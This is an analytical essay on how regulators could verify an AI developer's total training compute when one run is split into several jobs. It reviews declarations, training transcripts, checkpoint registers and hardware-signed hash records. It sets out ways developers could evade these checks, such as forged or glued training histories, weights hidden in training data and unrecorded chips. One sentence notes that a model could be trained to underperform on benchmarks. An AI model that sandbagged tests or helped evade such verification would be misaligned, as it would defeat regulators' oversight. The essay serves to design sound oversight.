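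In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a similar export rule on remote access to advanced chips, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent them in other countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more computing capacity than roughly 750 H100 chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centres and covers affiliates whose ultimate parent company is in a restricted country. If a data-centre customer refuses to provide information about its clients, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that suppliers may therefore need to find out about their customers' customers.

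Rules like this could expose a developer that divides jobs A to D among its own subsidiaries, but they would do much less to expose two companies with different owners that split the jobs between them. The American rule also measures how many chips a company can use at once, not the total compute that went into a model. A regulator would therefore learn who was behind job C but not whether it loaded B's checkpoint.

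### Checking a declared total

Heim and his co-authors also consider how a regulator could check a developer's reported compute. The easiest way is to ask for both the chip-based and model-based estimates and compare them. They treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A regulator could add a third estimate from energy use.

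This comparison can reveal a badly reported job but not a missing one. If the developer reports only job D, both of its estimates will be about 4 x 10^24 FLOP, so they will agree. Even a regulator that knew the true total of 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP would see a difference of a factor of only four. Heim and his co-authors concede that the comparison can't establish fraud, because all the figures come from the developer.

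A cloud company's records would be independent of the developer, unless the two are the same firm or closely connected. The records would give only an upper limit on a customer's training compute, because the customer may have used the chips for other work. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU would struggle to demand records from them, so the study suggests that developers could volunteer the records as proof.

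Regulators could also compile a register of large clusters from company announcements, chip makers' sales reports and, if necessary, satellite images. The revoked American executive order also required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100 chips. The 6,144 chips in the four-job example are far below that threshold. A register with a lower threshold would show who could have run an undeclared job, but it would not show whose model the job trained.

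A regulator could estimate a finished model's pretraining compute from its scores on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, because larger training runs tend to give better results. Unlike the other checks, this one could reveal a missing ancestor, because job D inherits what the model learned in A, B and C. If the model from D scores like one trained with 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP and the developer declares 4 x 10^24, the discrepancy needs explaining.

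An honest developer might have a good explanation for the gap, however. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, about 15 months of progress would produce a fourfold gap. Distillation from a stronger model also raises scores. Conversely, a developer could hide a gap by training its model to do badly on the tests. Benchmark results are therefore a reason to look at a model's history, and Heim and his co-authors propose using them this way in spot checks of models declared well below the threshold. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers. An employee who worked on job C would probably know where its starting weights came from, which none of the records discussed so far show.

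### What a declaration of model identity could add

The first algorithm already relies on customers to declare what a job is for. A regulator could also require them to declare which model the job trains, which checkpoint it starts from, and the hash of the checkpoint file.

The nearest existing document is the form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The form has rows for the model's name and for evidence of authenticity, such as a hash, "where available". A developer that modified or fine-tuned an existing model must name that model under "model dependencies", but only if it was already on the EU market. If the developer never released the checkpoints from jobs A, B and C, it could truthfully write "N/A" in that row for D. The hash identifies the file the developer distributes,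 not the one the developer started from.

The *Model Documentation Form* also has rows for total compute, training time in chip-days and the method of measurement. These would allow a comparison of two estimates, but they cover the whole model and don't list each job separately. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees the form only if it asks for it.

A declaration designed for linking jobs would need an entry for each one. For job C, it might contain the following.

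| Field | Entry for job C | What a verifier can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The name of the model in training | Other declarations under that name |
| Declared parent | B's final checkpoint | B's declaration |
| Hash of starting weights | Hash of B's final checkpoint | The output hash in B's declaration |
| Hash of final weights | Hash of C's final checkpoint | The starting hash in D's declaration |

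Names are the weakest entries, since a developer can rename a model between jobs, and even honest developers lose track of which checkpoint came from which. Hashes are more useful. If job C's starting hash equals job B's output hash, the verifier can link the two jobs without seeing the weights, even if they ran under different customers on different clouds. This would catch the hand-over that the customer totals miss, provided that both declarations are true.

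The developer should file the hash of a job's starting checkpoint before the job begins and the hash of its final checkpoint when it ends, so that it can't adjust either after learning what the verifier is looking for. It also has to keep the checkpoints, because a hash is of little use without the file it came from. The rules would need to specify a file format too, since converting a checkpoint changes its hash, and an honest developer could accidentally break the link between two jobs.

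Even then, a matching hash proves only that the developer knew the hash of B's checkpoint. Showing that job C loaded the file would take attestation. A developer that wants to split its total would more likely lie by omission, writing "random weights" for job C and leaving the parent blank. The verifier would then have no hash to compare and would need evidence of how C's training began.

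## Theoretical designs: training transcripts that must account for their starting weights

Shavit's 2023 design would make it harder for a developer to falsely declare that job C started from random weights, because the developer has to produce a training history that explains the weights its chips held. That history has to account for C's starting weights, so the verifier doesn't have to discover the link between B and C. Failure to account for them counts as a sign of guilt, much as it would in a financial audit.

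### From a hash on a chip to a training history

The design works in five steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses it, copies the slice of the model in its memory to the developer's own storage, and computes a hash of the copy.
2. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only this software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
3. The developer keeps the run's training transcript, including the exact order of the data. At first, the verifier receives only hashes of its contents.
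4. An inspector picks some of the developer's chips at random, reads their logged hashes and asks for the transcript behind each one.
5. The developer loads the copied slice and the transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier confirms that they match their hashes, then tests whether the training in the transcript would have produced the slice.

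The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand. The developer has to keep the slice as well as the hash because repeating the training never gives exactly the same numbers. The last step therefore has to allow for small differences, and a hash can only show whether two slices match exactly.

A slice contains millions or billions of values, which the run's settings and data almost completely determine. Shavit considers it plausible but unproven that a developer would find it very hard to construct a second legitimate history that ends in the same values.

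For his worked figures, he assumes that each chip logs a hash about once every ten days. At that rate, about 93 per cent of the 6,144 chips in the four-job example would log at least one hash during job C's 26 days. If a developer owned 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, an inspector would have to check about 770 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within 30 days. However, a hash from job A is not evidence of a violation, because the model was still far below the threshold at that point, and a hash from the end of job C is evidence of one only if its training transcript includes jobs A and B.

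### What the proof has to achieve

Shavit calls his requirement *proof-of-training-transcript*. A protocol that meets it has rules for how the developer trains and reports, and a test that the verifier applies to a transcript and the weights it is supposed to explain. It must satisfy two conditions:

- The test accepts a true transcript with a probability above 1 - δ1, where δ1 is small.
- Nobody can turn the true transcript into a false one that the test accepts with a probability above 1 - δ2, unless they spend at least F on computing it.

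A transcript is false if it differs substantially from the true one in its data or settings. The test may take at most J computing time, so a useful protocol has a small J and a large F. The second condition also depends on δ2. If δ2 were 0.01, the condition would rule out only forgeries that pass more than 99 per cent of the time, so a verifier would want δ2 close to 1.

The idea adapts *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which lets a model's owner prove that it did the training. The scheme is meant to stop a thief who has the finished weights but not the training history. The thief gains only if faking that history takes less work than training the model, so the scheme must make faking it take at least as much work as honest training.

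Shavit believes his problem is strictly harder than proof-of-learning because the cheater did the training, so it already has the true transcript and only needs to alter it. The cheater may also be willing to spend more than the training cost, perhaps double, if the forgery hides a forbidden run. Researchers had already found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test, and Shavit left the search for a secure and efficient protocol to future work. The verifier does have an advantage, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will apply. Verifiers could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods.

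### One long run reported as many short ones

Suppose the developer submits a transcript for job C that begins with B's final checkpoint and calls those weights the initialization. The data, settings and later checkpoints in the rest of the transcript are all real, and if the verifier re-ran any stretch of the training, it would get the declared result.

Whether this transcript is false depends on what counts as the run. The transcript leaves out two-thirds of the data if the run is A to C, but nothing if the run is C alone. The definition of proof-of-training-transcript takes the extent of the run as given, but the developer and verifier disagree about that extent. The protocol therefore needs a separate rule about starting weights.

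Under Shavit's seed rule, the verifier regenerates each run's starting weights from a seed. The rule works only if the seed is short and the generator is known. A 128-bit seed allows 2^128 possible starting points, whereas a single slice of the model has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, even with each weight rounded to one bit. The chance that some seed produces another run's trained weights is therefore effectively zero. But a seed as long as the model could encode those weights directly, and a developer could hide them inside a generator it wrote itself.

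Jia and colleagues use a looser check, a statistical test of whether each layer's starting weights follow the distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. The test ignores the position of each weight, so values from the right distribution would pass even if someone had deliberately arranged them. A seed fixes both the values and their positions, but a developer could still try many seeds and pick one that helps a forgery. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a developer can commit to its seed in a way the verifier can check.

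### What the seed rule costs

Applying the rule to each job separately would forbid most of what developers do after the first stage of pretraining. Fine-tuning jobs, restarts after a crash, and the thousands of continued jobs on ByteDance's platform do not start from weights generated from a seed.

A developer could comply by filing one transcript that runs from the seed through every later job, so that the transcript for D contained A, B and C. For one company this is expensive but possible. If it saved one checkpoint a day of about 6 terabytes (the size for a model like Beam), it would have to store about 620 terabytes for the four jobs until the verifier finished. A company that fine-tuned the same base model in 100 ways would have to submit the base model's transcript 100 times.

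A company that continues training from another developer's checkpoint usually can't comply, because the original developer has the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Small companies would have this problem too, because Shavit requires a transcript for every run on a sampled chip, however small. Otherwise the verifier can't tell whether a logged slice came from a small run or a large one.

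### A weaker rule whose totals still add up

A more practical rule would let a job start either from a seed or from a checkpoint that the verifier has already registered. Jia and colleagues proposed nearly the same rule for ownership disputes, to stop a thief from training a stolen model for a few more steps and claiming that the stolen weights were a lucky random start. Under their protocol, starting weights must either pass the statistical test or come with a proof of their own. The verifier records the proofs it has accepted, so it can check a parent checkpoint by looking it up. They call this a "chain of trust".

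The rule for adding up compute does not come from these designs. The claim that it gives correct totals is an inference, supported by a short proof by induction. Suppose the register lists each accepted job's own compute, its distinct ancestors and the hash of its final checkpoint. Assume that the verifier never accepts a false starting point and that the figure for each job's own compute is correct.

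When the first job is entered, the register is empty, so the job must have started from a seed. No training came before it, so its total is just its own compute, which is correct.

For each later entry, assume that all the existing entries are correct. If the new job started from a seed, its total is its own compute. If it started from a registered checkpoint, that checkpoint's entry already covers all the training that shaped its weights, so adding the new job's compute gives the correct total. If the job merges several registered checkpoints, the verifier combines their lists of ancestors, removes duplicates and adds up what remains.

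Every total in the register is therefore correct, however long the chain. The verifier has to check only one new link per job, and in the four-job example it would see the total pass 10^25 FLOP when it registered job C. The table shows how a developer could try to avoid this.

| What the developer claims about C's starting weights | What happens |
|---|---|
| They are B's registered checkpoint | The register shows 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP for C |
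| They came from a seed | The generator produces different weights |
| They are a small model that is already registered | The hash does not match |
| They are random weights with no seed (really B's checkpoint with a little noise added) | The verifier refuses the job, because the weights have neither a seed nor an entry |
| They are a separate model with its own short history from a seed | The claim succeeds only if the forged history passes the verifier's test |

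The noise in the fourth row breaks the match between B and C, which would help the developer if the verifier only compared declared hashes. Here it leaves the developer with weights it can't explain. The developer could also give false starting weights in the transcript, but then re-running the first stretch of training would produce different weights from those the transcript records. The developer could still try to forge a training history, so the argument depends on how well the verifier can test a single job.

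If the compute estimate for each job is within 30 per cent of the true figure, so is the total for the chain. But the risk of wrongly rejecting an honest chain grows with its length, because the chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances for each job, as Jia and colleagues show. If an honest job passes 99 per cent of the time, a chain of four passes 96 per cent of the time and a chain of 30 only 74 per cent. The K2-Horizon team restarted more than 30 times in a single phase of training. A verifier would therefore need to treat restarts as part of the same job, or allow a second test.

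### Starting points without a transcript

The induction fails if the register contains a checkpoint that never went through the test. Under Jia and colleagues' protocol, a developer must either provide a proof for its starting weights or start from random ones. The protocol makes no provision for starting from a trained model whose history nobody can prove, though such models are common. The solutions below are inferences from this rule.

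The most common case is a model that a developer downloads from the internet. The verifier could ask the publisher for a transcript or, failing that, register the model with an estimate of its compute. Registering it at zero would let a developer train A and B out of the verifier's sight, publish the result under another name, download it and start job C with none of the earlier compute counted. Any estimate that is too low causes a smaller version of this problem, because the error carries over to every model trained from the original. Suppose a published model took 8 x 10^24 FLOP and the register lists 5 x 10^24. A developer that adds 4 x 10^24 would have a recorded total of 9 x 10^24, under the EU threshold, when the true figure is 1.2 x 10^25. The verifier would be safer using the highest plausible estimate unless somebody proves a lower one.

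The records would have a similar gap for models trained before logging began. No chip logged a hash for them, and their developers may have deleted the intermediate checkpoints. A verifier could set a start date and ask developers to file the hash of every checkpoint they hold on that day. Nobody can compute the hash of a model that does not exist yet, so a developer could not later pass off a new checkpoint as an old one, though it could still understate the compute used to train the old ones. Old chips prolong the problem because, according to Shavit, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the security features his design needs. He expects these chips to matter less as newer ones get faster.

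A checkpoint from another country may have a valid transcript that its government won't share. To add up the model's compute, the receiving country would need only a statement signed by the foreign verifier, giving the checkpoint's hash, its total compute and a list of its ancestors with the compute for each. The list would prevent double counting if a developer later merged the checkpoint with a related model. However, the receiving country would have to trust the other country's tests. Shavit considers a related case, in which several developers pool their chips for one run, and suggests that an international verifier could monitor them as if they were a single owner. A shared register would also remove the need for one country to trust another's statements, but rival states would have to agree to it.

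With such entries in the register, a model's total is the compute from proven jobs plus the values assigned to unproven starting points. The verifier should record the two parts separately, because a total of 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP, of which 8 x 10^24 is estimated, is much weaker evidence than the same total with every job proven.

### How later designs treat starting weights

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed later account. It draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. Its list of ways to catch false training claims includes a check, credited to Choi and colleagues, that the initialization is "verifiably random". The list also includes a check that any model in large-scale use has a declared training history, but marks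 it as not applicable to training jobs. The list therefore contains the seed rule but no explicit equivalent of the rule for registered checkpoints.

Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. If each certificate also identified the starting weights, a verifier could fill this gap by following the certificates back from D to A.

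The paper also describes a way around the seed rule. A developer could write "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with finished values hidden in the training data. Job C could then start from a genuine seed and load B's weights in its first step. A verifier who re-ran that step would get a matching result. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to have the normal structure of training, in which each step updates the weights by adding a simple function of the calculated corrections. As an example, they limit that function to 10,000 characters, far too few to contain a model.

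A developer could also forge a history by "glue-ing" parts of different runs together. To make B's checkpoint appear to have taken little compute, it could join a short run from a real seed to the last stretch of job B. Only the join would be false. If the transcript had 1,000 stretches, a verifier that re-ran ten at random would have a 1 per cent chance of picking the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running low-compute tests on every stretch, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

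Several designs require the developer to commit to parts of the run in advance. Shavit suggests having the chips log a hash of the settings and training data at the start, before anyone knows the final weights. This makes it hard to invent a history later, but it is unclear how to apply it to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training. The developer could still commit to the starting weights, since they exist before the job begins. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking whether training happened as described, a developer posts its dataset, model design and procedure beforehand. The framework relies partly on the fact that a few training steps are nearly reproducible from a committed starting state and order of data. But a commitment to a starting state shows only which weights the job began with, so the verifier would still need a register to know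 how much compute had gone into them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes having the hardware keep the total. A secure processor would block any operation that took a training run over a compute limit, including one that merged or continued from earlier results. The processor would need a trustworthy running total for every checkpoint it loaded, which is the same information the register holds. This would prevent violations instead of detecting them afterwards, but it would also give whoever set the rules easy and extensive control over how people use the chips.

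None of this helps if job C never enters the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, a way to limit undeclared jobs in which a data centre's operator shows that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. For a chain of jobs, whether too little remains depends on the period the accounting covers. Suppose an operator has ten times as many chips as the four-job example and can't account for 5 per cent of their time. At the pace in the example, the unaccounted time would be enough for 10^25 FLOP in about 130 days, if the developer carried a checkpoint from one month to the next. A monthly limit that looks harmless could therefore leave room for a complete training run.

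### What anyone has built

Some parts of these designs already exist. Jia and colleagues released code for proof-of-learning and tested it, and Choi and colleagues report experiments in which their tests caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. According to Baker and colleagues, a developer has published a limited version of the signed certificates as open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute has used security features of this kind in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, but for confidential safety evaluations, not for linking training jobs.

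Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around the hardware-based methods until much more research is done. They also caution that the tests for forged transcripts have been tried only in limited experiments, and that a new kind of attack could defeat these tests. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would need less preparation, though a small, loyal team could keep a secret.

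Their proposals apply to "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Job C used 6,144 chips for 26 days, so it would fall outside this definition by itself. To catch compute structuring, a verifier would have to apply the definition to the whole chain of jobs, which it could identify only with records of jobs too small to qualify.

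## Hash records made when a checkpoint is loaded and saved

Shavit's chips would hash the weights in their memory at random moments, and the developer would have to explain those hashes afterwards. A simpler method makes hashes only when a job loads or saves a checkpoint. The hardware hashes the checkpoint that the job loads, counts the job's operations, hashes the checkpoint that it saves, and signs the three results together. Unlike hashes that the developer declares, these signed records would be evidence that job C loaded the file that job B saved.

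Researchers have built systems that sign the two hashes, but they have tested the closest prototypes on only one or two accelerators (the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training). The operation count exists only in designs.

### What the hardware signs

The record depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that, for attestation, the processor signs a hash of the environment's starting code and configuration with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The signed report also includes a value the verifier supplied, so the prover can't pass off an old report as new.

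Combining the published designs, a training job would go through these steps:

1. The host processor measures the training software, and each accelerator reports its own firmware and settings. The host checks the reports and opens an encrypted connection to each accelerator.
2. The software loads the starting checkpoint into protected memory and hashes it there. If the job starts from scratch, the software generates the weights from a seed and records the seed.
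3. A counter adds up the operations while the job trains.
4. When the software saves a checkpoint, it hashes the copy in protected memory before writing it to disk.
5. The processor signs one statement that contains the measurement of the software, the verifier's value, the starting hash, the count so far and the hash of the saved checkpoint.

The software has to hash the copy in protected memory because the prover controls the disk. If it hashed the file on disk, the prover could swap in another file before training began. The single signature also matters because separate signatures for each item would let a developer pair the hashes from job B with the operation count from a short test run.

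The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show what it does, so someone the verifier trusts has to read the code once and confirm that it trains the same weights it hashes.

The count has to come from the hardware because the verifier can't check a declared count without a lot of computation. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* points out that a developer could declare an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints when the true number was far larger, and that a verifier could be sure of the number only by repeating the steps.

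A job should produce a statement for every checkpoint it saves, since the next job may not start from the last one. If job B started from a checkpoint that A saved three-quarters of the way through, B's total would include 3 x 10^24 FLOP from A instead of the full 4 x 10^24.

### Following the statements back to a random start

For the four-job example, the verifier would hold these statements. The letters stand for hashes.

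| Statement | Starting point | Operations counted | Saved checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | Seed | 4 x 10^24 | p |
| Job B | p | 4 x 10^24 | q |
| Job C | q | 4 x 10^24 | r |
| Job D | r | 4 x 10^24 | s |

The verifier starts with the finished model, whose hash is s, and finds the statement that lists s as the saved checkpoint. That statement lists r as the starting point, so the verifier next finds the job that saved r, and continues until it reaches a seed. The four jobs' compute counts add up to 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP. The search works even if the jobs ran in different countries under different customer names.

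If a developer withheld C's statement, D's statement would still contain r, and no other statement would account for it. The verifier would then know that D had an undeclared ancestor, though not how much compute was missing. Detecting the omission is the main advantage over a form on which the developer could write "random weights" and leave the parent blank.

The search fails if two statements list the same saved checkpoint with different histories. This could happen if a developer hid finished weights in the training data, a trick that Baker and colleagues describe. One statement would then have a valid signature but a tiny compute count. A cautious verifier would use the larger total and then read the code behind the smaller one.

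### Hashing a checkpoint that no single machine holds

Each machine in a large job holds only part of the model, so each would hash its own part. Software then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash remains. The signed statement needs to contain only this final hash, which is the root of a hash tree.

A tree also lets a verifier check a small part of a checkpoint without needing the rest. A model with a trillion weights has a checkpoint of about 12 terabytes, including optimizer state, which divides into three million blocks of 4 megabytes. A verifier that already has the root can confirm any one block using that block and 22 other hashes. The hashes total less than a kilobyte.

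The rules for dividing the checkpoint into blocks must come first, however. ByteDance's software can save a run from eight chips and resume it on six. If each chip's slice were one block of the tree, the six slices would produce a different root from the eight, even though the weights were the same. The rules must therefore define blocks by their position in the model, such as the first million weights of a particular layer, regardless of which chip holds them. When a block is split across two chips, one must send its share to the other.

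Another kind of hash gives the same value whatever order the data is read in. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use one for training records that the software reads in random order. They hash each record together with its index number and multiply the results. They suggest that the method could also cover weights. Each machine could then hash its blocks in any order, although everyone would still have to agree on the blocks.

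For hashes to match, the number format must also be the same. Developers often store weights as 32-bit numbers during training and as 16-bit numbers for use. The conversion rounds each weight slightly, which changes the hash completely. Changing the file format also changes the hash if the software hashes the file as stored, because the same numbers appear in a different order or under different labels. Hashing the numbers in a standard order solves the file format problem but not the rounding problem.

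Weights and optimizer state should have separate root hashes, because developers often load only the weights when they start a new stage of training. If one hash covered both, discarding the optimizer state would break the link between the two jobs.

The same applies to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the original model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a signed hash that covers a base model and its adapter together. This identifies exactly which model ran, but recording the base separately would help trace lineage, because a verifier could then recognise it under a different adapter.

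### Why conversions and merges need records of their own

A matching hash is nearly conclusive evidence that a job started from a declared checkpoint, but a mismatch proves very little. The developer may have started from an unrelated model, rounded the weights of a declared one to 16 bits, or changed the last digit of a single weight to hide the link. The hashes differ equally in all three cases, so they can't distinguish an honest conversion from a deliberate change. Recognising a slightly altered model requires comparing the weights themselves.

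The chain of statements shifts this problem onto the developer. If job C loads a file whose hash matches no recorded hash, the developer has to explain where it came from, so the verifier doesn't have to work out which model it resembles. An honest developer can explain the file only if it recorded the conversion.

Suppose the developer converts B's final checkpoint to 16-bit numbers before starting job C. The conversion program would run in a trusted execution environment like any other job and produce a statement with q as its starting point, a negligible compute count and a new saved hash, q2. C's statement would then have q2 as its starting point. The verifier would follow one more link in the chain, and the total would barely change.

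Chantasantitam and colleagues have built a record of this kind for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. The record contains hashes of the model before and after quantization and of an identifier for the method. Quantizing a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 813 seconds with the record and 774 seconds without it.

A merge works the same way, except that its statement has two or more starting hashes. In the earlier example of a code branch and a science branch, the verifier would follow both hashes back to the base model and count the base model's statement once. Averaging takes almost no compute, so a job declared as a merge with a count near 10^24 would actually be a training job.

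Developers frequently convert files, often on an ordinary computer that can't sign anything. If only the format changed, a verifier with access to the parent checkpoint could repeat the conversion on a trusted machine and compare the hashes. This takes little compute, but the hashes will match only if the conversion has no random element and the developer kept the program and its settings.

### What hashing costs

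Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, timed the hashing used in a system for settling disputes over outsourced training. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-weight Llama model took about 15 seconds on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At 12 bytes per weight, the data totals 96 gigabytes, so the hashing speed was about 6.4 gigabytes a second.

The prototype from Chantasantitam and colleagues appears to be much slower. It spent about 27 seconds on hashing when it answered a single question with a 15-gigabyte Llama model. Presumably nearly all of that time went to hashing the model, at roughly 0.55 gigabytes a second. The table applies both speeds to larger checkpoints, assuming that every machine holds an equal share and leaving out the time to read the file from storage.

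| Checkpoint | One machine at 6.4 GB/s | One machine at 0.55 GB/s | 1,000 machines at 0.55 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, 501 billion weights (6 TB) | 16 minutes | 3 hours | 11 seconds |
| A trillion weights (12 TB) | 31 minutes | 6 hours | 22 seconds |

At the faster speed, a single machine would need about an hour in total to hash a trillion-weight checkpoint at the start and end of job C, less than 0.2 per cent of the job's 26 days. But a developer doesn't know in advance which checkpoint it will need after a failure, so it would have to hash all of them. With a checkpoint every 33 minutes, one machine could barely keep up. Even at the slower speed, a thousand machines could hash each checkpoint in under half a minute.

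*Sentry* (2025) hashes models and datasets on the GPU as they load into its memory, and reports up to 269 times the speed of a CPU baseline. The hash covers the copy that the GPU will use, which is the copy a lineage record needs to identify.

### What researchers have built

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a small system, was the first of these to sign a training result with trusted hardware. It trained models inside a protected area of an Intel processor, and the hardware signed hashes of the training data, the settings and the finished model. The system did not use accelerators, so it cannot be used to train large language models.

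The later system, which three of the same researchers worked on with Chantasantitam, runs in a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with one Nvidia H100. The signed report for fine-tuning contains hashes of the starting model, settings, data and resulting model, so it already links a parent model to the model derived from it. For training from scratch, the report lists the architecture and the data but not the starting weights. A job that continued pretraining from a checkpoint would therefore need the fine-tuning form of the report. Neither form includes an operation count.

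| Operation | Model | Time without the record | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Quantization | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12.9 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

Hashing the training data record by record took almost all of the 24 extra minutes for GPT-2. When the team loaded the whole dataset into protected memory and hashed it once, all the hashing for the run took 2.3 seconds. A lineage record that covered only weights would therefore add very little time. The comparison leaves out the protected virtual machine's own overhead, because the team took both measurements inside it.

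A model on one chip is far smaller in scale than job C, which used 6,144 chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could sign for its share of the data, but they leave distributed training to future work. They also discuss Atlas, a system in which trusted hardware signs the inputs and outputs of each step in a model's production and publishes the signed statements to a log. That log resembles the register a verifier would need, but Atlas doesn't cover the work done on accelerators.

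In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step instead of only the start and end of a job. Each entry contains hashes of the data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step. The weight and optimizer hashes after one step must match those before the next, so nobody can swap the weights between steps without causing a mismatch.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be too slow. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hash the smaller result, which they call a sketch. They prove that any change that leaves the sketch the same must alter more than a few weights. They also tried to train a model with 100 million weights to change its behaviour without changing its sketch, and could not do so in any useful way. On a model with 2 billion weights split across two chips, their system added at most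 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

The system also reruns a random 1 per cent of the training steps to check that the declared training produces the recorded result. This works well against the tested attacks, which spread undeclared data over many steps. But a developer seems to need only one false step to hide a parent, by replacing random weights with trained ones, and a 1 per cent sample would probably miss it. To check lineage, a verifier would also need the test that Baker and colleagues recommend for sudden jumps in the weights.

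The signature in this system comes from a program that Liu and Sharma designed to be hard to read or copy, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. This assumption may be adequate for a research leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but it is weak for a developer that controls its own data centre and has a reason to avoid a regulatory duty.

### Signing a published model

Model signing is a simpler use of hashes. A publisher signs the hash of a model's files with its own key, and anyone who downloads the model can check that nobody has altered it since. This would help a verifier identify a published model as the starting point of a later job. However, the signature doesn't verify the model's origin, so a company could validly sign a model it had built from an undeclared parent.

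Hash records also don't show which model customers are using. The chain in the four-job example ends at a saved checkpoint with hash s, and a company could submit that checkpoint to the regulator while selling access to another model. To rule this out, each answer would need a signed certificate identifying the weights that produced it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no vendor sells this. Anthropic and Google come closest by signing a model's intermediate reasoning, but those signatures don't cover the whole path from question to answer.

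### Designs that count the operations

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could include meters for quantities such as clock cycles. Metering one chip seems fairly simple, but a model's total compute is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and adding up their readings can go wrong.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example in which one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept a single running tally and added any tally it received, the first chip would reach 5,000.

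Their solution is a log with a separate entry for each chip. A small processor on each chip's network connection, through which all data must pass, would work as follows:

1. Every chip switches off and on at the start, which clears its memory.
2. The processor gives the chip a new identifier and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips it hasn't seen before, and for the others it keeps the higher count.

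The log then lists all the operations that could have influenced the data. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, and one for job C's 6,144 chips would be under 200 kilobytes. When a checkpoint leaves the cluster, the processor signs a certificate that includes the log.

The detailed log would also solve the double-counting problem for merged models. The certificates for the code branch and the science branch would contain the same entries for the base model's training, so a verifier could combine the two lists and count those entries only once. The totals would still need some interpretation, because they would include any evaluations that a chip ran between training steps, and the European Commission leaves evaluations out.

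Petrie and Aarne published this design in April 2025 as a proposal, without building a prototype of the counting system or measuring its overhead. They did describe a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, which is one possible source for the count.

### Weights that don't pass through the record

A signed statement covers only the loaded weights that the software has identified as weights. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, the developer declares which parts of memory hold the weights and which hold the data. The software then has to check the declaration, and they list as an open problem how to do this reliably when a developer disguises its code. Weights could be loaded as supposed training data, or saved inside an output file that looks harmless.

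Weights are small enough to hide in this way. Stored as 16-bit numbers, Beam's weights would take up only about 1 per cent as much space as its pretraining text. Petrie and Aarne propose hashing everything that enters the cluster and having an auditor examine random samples of it. If 1 per cent of the data were weights that the developer had not disguised as text, an auditor who opened 500 random pieces would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding some.

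They also suggest that the hardware accept outside data only if its hash has been on record for, say, three months, which would avoid inspecting the data. A developer could still smuggle in a checkpoint, but would have to wait three months each time. For jobs A to D, that would add nine months to a training run of three and a half months. Honest developers would face the same wait after every interruption unless the hardware accepted signed checkpoints without delay.

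A developer could also mix in ordinary chips, which could pass weights to the compliant chips without leaving a record. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips require a signed certificate from every chip they work with, or that the host processor list all the chips in the cluster in its statement.

Some certificates might never reach the verifier. To make such gaps detectable, each chip could count the certificates it has produced, in storage that only allows the number to rise. If a chip's count is 12 and the developer has handed over 11 certificates, the verifier knows that one is missing. The chip could also record each job's computing time on that job's certificate, for use in compute accounting.

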